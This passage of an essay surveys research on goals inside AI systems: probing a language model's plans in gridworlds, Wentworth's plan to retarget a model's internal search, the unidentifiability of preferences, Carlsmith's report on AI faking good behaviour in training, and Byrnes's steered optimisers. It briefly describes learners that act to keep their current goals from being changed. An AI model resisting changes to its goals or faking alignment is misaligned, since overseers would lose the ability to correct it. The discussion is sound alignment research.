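It is harder to tell what happens to the goal once it is inside a trained network. In a recent experiment, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through small text grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key 17 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short but one had a useless key on it, the model chose the route with the key about two-thirds of the time, and it reached the goal square slightly less often than when there was no key.

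The researchers also trained probes to read the model's map of the grid and its next few moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe correctly predicted all four of its next moves 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for guessing among four directions. After the reasoning, this fell to 9 per cent, but accuracy on the next move alone rose from 40 to 54 per cent. So the activations contain some information about a plan several moves long. The evidence is weaker than for Sokoban, because the researchers read the plans without changing them, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

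Over half of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the map read by the probe were accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was heading for the goal but had misjudged where things were. That may be right, but in an open grid two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a mistaken map would make many bad moves look sensible by chance.

The key is the most interesting part of this experiment for our question because the model seems to favour it, though the instructions gave no reason to. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from descriptions of games, where collecting a key is nearly always useful. This fits the lookup reading fairly well, but it would also fit a general planner with a bias or a small subagent that collects keys.

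To test whether the model goes to the useless key out of mere habit, we could put a wall across its usual route and see whether it makes a detour. If it did, we would still need to find out whether it plans routes to keys separately or uses the same planning that takes it to the goal square. One way would be to find and remove the activations that represent the key, then see whether the model could still reach the goal. If it could, we would then need to disable whatever plans the route to the goal and see whether the model could still reach a key.

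## Whether the underlying optimiser must be understood first

If we could find the machinery that plans the language model's routes, we could keep that machinery running and give it a different goal instead of disabling it. Some researchers would do the same with any general optimiser: first understand its machinery, then choose its goals. Others would begin with an account of goals and decisions, or with the process that produced the machinery. A third group thinks goals and machinery form together, so nobody can finish work on one before starting on the other.

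### Finding the search and changing its target

John Wentworth describes the machinery-first plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. The plan assumes that a capable AI system contains a general-purpose search whose goal is an input, like the setting on a thermostat. It also assumes what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, that minds that learn from the same world end up with much the same concepts, so the system will have a concept close to whatever people want it to aim at. Researchers with good enough tools for reading the network would find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's target.

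If this worked, it wouldn't matter which goal the system had picked up in training. Most plans for controlling AI have to prevent mismatches like the maze network's tendency to head for the corner, but Wentworth would overwrite the goal. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, and he guesses that "do what the user intends" would be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

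Rohin Shah asked whether we could easily retarget an adult human if we could read and edit her brain. He expected not, while Wentworth expected we basically could. On Wentworth's view, an editor could replace the traveller's goal of reaching Edinburgh with reaching Cardiff, and she would plan that journey just as well. The editor would have to change her outermost goal, because her search also calls itself on subgoals such as finding her railcard. Wentworth added that she would then be quite unlike a normal person, because she would pursue her target single-mindedly.

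Shah wasn't sure where the concepts would be in such a system, and the plan depends on connecting one of them to the search. He also thought the goals might be outside the search. A system could decide what to do in some other way and use a search routine only for well-defined problems, much as the traveller uses a journey-planning website. Changing what she types into the website would send her to the wrong station once, but wouldn't change where she wants to go. Finally, Shah asked why, if a system could work well with one fixed goal written into it, training hadn't already written in the goal of getting reward.

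Another reader pointed to the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, but much of its strength comes from rules of thumb for judging who is winning and from tables of solved endgames. If its goal were to collect pawns instead of winning, the tables would be useless and it would need new rules of thumb. Wentworth's view that heuristics depend mostly on the setting may be right for road trips, but it is less convincing for chess, because programmers designed nearly everything in Stockfish to help it win.

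OpenAI later released models that use a lot of computation to reason before they answer, and some readers thought this supported Wentworth. Shah agreed that people can easily redirect such models by changing the prompt or the program that scores their answers. But he said this was different from finding an explicit goal inside a model and replacing it, which he seriously doubted would be possible in the first AI systems to transform society.

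The plan also needs much better tools than researchers have. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), methods for explaining these models are still far from accounting for all their behaviour and capabilities. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks in favour of more practical work that it can test on today's models. Retargeting requires tools that can find both the concept and the search. Shah prefers methods that would benefit from partial tools. For instance, if two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, one can help the judge by pointing out a single suspicious concept that is active in the other.

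In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (31 December 2025), Wentworth still intends to retarget the search, but nearly all his research is on an earlier step, understanding abstraction. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only facts useful for predicting the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Any mind predicting the gas would have to use those quantities, whatever its design.

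A commenter replied that many of the concepts people care about, such as what counts as funny or as love, may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might have no natural concept for them. If so, we can't just look for the right goal among the system's concepts, and would first need to know a good deal about human goals and where they come from.

### What an ideal agent should do

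Nobody had to study a brain to work out that cyclic preferences can cost their owner money. Decision theorists reached that conclusion by asking what a sensible agent would do, and the same method gave them expected utility theory. The best-known defence of working in this order comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three *levels of analysis*. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe them as follows:

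- The *computational* level covers the problem that a system solves and the ideal solution to it.
- The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and procedures that the system uses to get close to that solution.
- The *implementation* level covers how a physical system, such as a brain or a chip, carries out those procedures.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier scans the shopping. We can understand this without knowing whether the register stores numbers in decimal or binary, or whether it contains gears or transistors.

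Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that studying only neurons would never explain perception, just as studying only feathers would never explain flight. We need aerodynamics to see what feathers are for. He also thought it pointless to try to understand a complicated calculation by following a computer's transistors. But he didn't reject the study of mechanism. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* interprets the computational level as specifying what an account of a mechanism has to explain. Shimon Edelman, writing about Marr's legacy, says that a complete explanation needs all three levels, but that a clear hypothesis about the computational level is especially important at the start of a project.

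Ku and colleagues call decision theory the most celebrated use of this approach in cognitive science. Theorists first derived what a rational agent should do from a few axioms, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could then show that people systematically break those axioms. The same method works on language models. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to one, but GPT-4's estimates systematically don't, and its errors resemble people's. A researcher can discover this without examining the network's internals, and then has something specific to look for there.

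So a theory of ideal decisions can be developed before an account of the machinery, but it may still depend on assumptions about that machinery. For example, Wentworth and Lorell's argument against incomplete preferences applies to a short-sighted agent but not to Petersen's planner, so whether it applies to the traveller depends partly on her memory and foresight, which belong to Marr's algorithmic level.

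Marr's method is also easiest to use when we already know what something is for. We know what a cash register is for because shopkeepers bought it to add up prices. But we are still trying to find out the traveller's goals, and we can't learn them from an account of how an ideal agent pursues its goals. A theorem shows why we also can't work backwards to them from what she does.

### The saver and the hopeless spender

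Another traveller might always buy the cheapest ticket. The natural explanation is that he likes saving money and is good at it, but he could instead love spending money and be so bad at getting what he wants that he always picks the worst option by his own standards.

| Ticket | Price | Reward if he likes saving | Reward if he likes spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5.40 | £30 | −30 | 30 |
| Slow route | £45 | −45 | 45 |
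| Later train | £60 | −60 | 60 |

A planner that maximises the reward for saving and one that minimises the reward for spending both pick the 5.40, and they will make the same choice from any other list of tickets.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a general problem. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. For any planner *p*, we can define its negative, −*p*, as the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with the opposite one. It follows that

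(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

The pair with two minus signs always produces the same behaviour as the original, however rational or irrational the original is. If the original pair says that the woman who spent her concert money on dinner has a hyperbolic planner and likes concerts, the negated pair says that she has a reversed hyperbolic planner and hates them. Watching her in more situations won't show which pair is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them.

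Any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Adding two minus signs hardly makes the program longer, so the saver and the hopeless spender are about equally simple explanations.

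It also favours some explanations that seem absurd. One is that the person has no preferences, only a planner that produces whatever he does. Another is that he is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else. We can write either explanation by adding a few lines to a description of his behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behaviour.

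A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it also has to separate his mistakes from his wishes. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of this bias for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to express the sensible explanation in a single character.

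Whether he is a saver or a spender matters as soon as we try to help him. An assistant that took him for a saver would buy him the £30 ticket, while one that took him for a spender would buy the £60 ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which we can't learn from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

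Looking inside the person's brain would help a little. If we changed the part we took to be the goal and his behaviour changed to match, we could rule out a planner that ignores its goal. It is harder to rule out a planner that minimises its reward, paired with a reward of the opposite sign. Suppose a signal in his brain gets stronger as the price of a ticket falls, and he buys the ticket with the strongest signal. We could call the signal a reward that he maximises or the negative of a reward that he minimises, and the neurons would be the same either way. To choose between these descriptions, we would probably ask whether he seems pleased with his cheap ticket, which relies on an assumption about what pleasure means.

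Even an observer who knows exactly how the planner works can't fully recover the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an agent that chooses better options more often, in a known way, with known consequences and a known discount factor *β*. We can give every situation *s* any number Φ(*s*) and change the reward for an action that leads to situation *s*′ to

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *β*E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*),

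and the agent's behaviour stays the same. For example, let *β* be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in York and zero everywhere else. Going to York now earns an extra 4.5. Leaving it one step later costs 5, which is worth 4.5 from the start of the journey, so the two cancel. We therefore can't tell from a traveller's route whether she enjoys arriving in York or merely passes through it.

This ambiguity is less serious than the minus signs, because economists and computer scientists have both found assumptions that remove it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two fields use different assumptions because they have different aims. It also reports that some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever possible reward is the true one, so we may be able to predict how the traveller would react to a new timetable without learning what she thinks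 of York.

### Goals mixed with abilities

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't separate a person's planner from their goal, but the framework assumes that the person has both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether real minds divide this way, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He describes *clean* goal-directedness, in which a mind has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the engine without altering it. In *messy* goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses, desires and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which of these are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

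Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but he enjoys doing the farm's tasks efficiently. If both had clean minds, the job would be a means for Bob and an end for Fred, and they might do it equally well. Carlsmith expects Fred to do it better, because Bob would be distracted by horror and would hesitate to push the animals into cages. Bob's compassion affects what he notices and how he moves as well as what he wants.

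Carlsmith points out that spies and people who work only for the money often do good work for goals that aren't their own, so there are limits to how far goals and the ability to pursue them are mixed together. He thinks people are somewhere in the middle. They can take on an unfamiliar task and reason through it, which suggests a reusable engine, but they also grab a biscuit from the jar without having decided to. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may beat one who reasons about every trade, even if those instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects AI systems that have to work quickly in a limited range of settings to be partly messy for the same reason. He admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction.

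If a mind is messy, giving it a new goal is much harder, because no single part of it holds the goal and could be edited. We also can't explain such a mind's goals before we understand the rest of it. For example, we couldn't describe a person's compassion properly without describing their attention and reflexes.

Thane Ruthenis's essay *Value Formation* tries to explain how such a mixture could arise and what might become of it. Ruthenis imagines a system that training, or evolution, changes only through small improvements. It starts as a collection of simple heuristics that respond to particular situations, and later acquires a general-purpose search. Making that search pursue the training objective straight away would bypass the heuristics and lose everything they had captured about the world. Training won't make that change because it would make the system worse, so the heuristics continue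 to control the search. They can determine which problems it works on, as when pain makes a person think only about relief. They can also make it avoid certain plans, as fear does, or override its conclusions, as when someone jumps back from a snake.

Ruthenis then expects the search to infer from the heuristics what they seem to be for. A man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he really values status, and will then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. The conclusion can depend on the order of experiences. A woman might like pictures of spiders and like reading about them, but panic when one is near. If she lives where spiders are rare, she may conclude that she likes them, and after moving somewhere with many, she may decide that she likes them only from a distance. If she had experienced all three reactions equally often from the start, she might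 have decided that spiders are quite interesting but horrible.

On this account, we couldn't work out her values from either her search or her original heuristics alone. But Ruthenis thinks a mind becomes more effective as it combines its many small goals into a few consistent ones, so a system that starts out messy may end up clean. Someone who studied it late enough could then treat its goal as an input, as Wentworth wants to. Ruthenis adds that the order in which a network combines its values might matter less once its parameters stop changing, because a very capable system could undo a bad combination and try again.

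There is little direct evidence for this story about how minds could develop. In an earlier essay on the same subject, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis warns that his detailed account of a process nobody has observed must be wrong. But one part of the story, the competition between heuristics and search, fits the experiments on habits in rats.

### Starting with the process that produced it

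We often know much more about how a system came to exist than about what is inside it. Ku and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands language models, but people wrote down the objective that training optimises, which at first is to predict the next token. Starting with what we know better means, in Hubinger and co-authors' terms, studying the base optimiser and its objective before the system they produce.

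Knowing that a system learned to predict text is enough to make some surprising predictions about it. It should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if how common the answer is has no bearing on the task. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51 per cent of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent if it was an unlikely series of words.

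But the training objective doesn't determine what a system will pursue. The Sokoban network's plans, for example, didn't fully match its reward. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people use contraception. If we understand the process, we know which tendencies to look for, but we still have to check what it produced.

Steven Byrnes thinks Hubinger and his colleagues' picture leaves out an important way a system can get its goals. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020), he describes a *steered optimiser*, a learner that a second system guides throughout its life.

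| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process does | Runs the inner system, scores it, then adjusts its design | Watches the inner system as it runs and sends it rewards or other signals |
| Where the inner system comes from | The outer process discovers it | Programmers write a learning algorithm |
| How many runs it needs | Probably millions | One long one, or a few |
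| How well people can understand it, without special tools | Not at all | Well at first, then less and less as it learns |

Byrnes believes the human brain fits both columns. Evolution searched over designs for the whole brain, and within each lifetime the steering subsystem guides the learning subsystem. When someone tries a new food and loves it, a steering signal gives her a new goal, and she may then use all her intelligence to find a shop that sells it. A mouse's hunger neurons seem to do something similar.

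He thinks future AI systems are at least as likely to be steered optimisers as products of a search over algorithms. One reason is that if a system needs years of experience to build a model of the world, a search that can adjust its design only after each complete run will be extremely slow. He also says programmers might have to steer such a system instead of writing its goal into the code. If it learns all its concepts from experience, it starts with no concept of a paperclip to which they could attach the goal of making paperclips.

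If Byrnes is right, to understand a person's goals we should study the signals that steer her, and evolution matters mainly because it produced the steering system. But a learner can come to understand how it is being steered and use that knowledge to influence what it will want later. Someone who knows that trying a drug would make her want more of it may refuse because she doesn't want to acquire that goal. Byrnes describes practically every productivity hack as a way of manipulating one's own future rewards. He told a commenter that he wouldn't mind losing his taste for chocolate, but that if trying to improve the world stopped feeling worthwhile, he would want to alter his brain to restore that feeling.

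A complete description of the steering system would therefore let us predict which goals an experience would give the traveller, but to predict whether she would avoid the experience, we would also need to know what she already believes and wants. Byrnes also suggests that people with good tools could steer an AI by adding or editing its goals directly. Wentworth expects that researchers might have to retarget a search repeatedly while a system is still training, so the two proposals could look quite similar in practice.

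### Where the number of subagents matters

The case for understanding the underlying optimiser first is weakest if a mind consists entirely of subagents. If Sleep, Dinner and Savings each had their own planner, someone who retargeted one of them would still face opposition from the other two, and would have to understand each planner separately. Knowing how the subagents arose and how they resolve conflicts would probably be more useful. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis suggests that several small optimisers might appear in different parts of a network and begin to take it over, and that this may explain subagents. He expects that with enough training, one of them would win or they would merge. In that case, the number of subagents in a mind would depend on how far training had progressed.

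If separate motives share one planner, it makes sense to study the planner in Wentworth's way and the motives in Byrnes's. Retargeting the planner might then work only temporarily. The traveller retargeted to Cardiff would still get hungry and use the same planner to find lunch. To make the new goal last, an editor would also have to deal with the sources of the other goals.

A unitary mind suits Wentworth's plan only if its goal can be cleanly separated from the rest of the mind and replaced. Nothing in Carlsmith's example suggests that Bob's compassion is a subagent, since it may have no separate means of pursuing its ends and nobody could remove it without changing how he sees and moves. His mind could be a single process and still have no separate place for a new goal. A mind made of many subagents might be quite easy to redirect if they all used one well-designed planner and we could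 find where it receives their goals.

Decision theory depends much less on the answer. We can ask how the traveller ought to weigh an hour's sleep against £10 whether she has one planner, three or none, though with a committee we must also ask whether its members can keep their bargains. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't depend on the answer at all. If we reverse the preferences of every committee member and have each vote for whatever it likes least, the committee will buy the same tickets as before.
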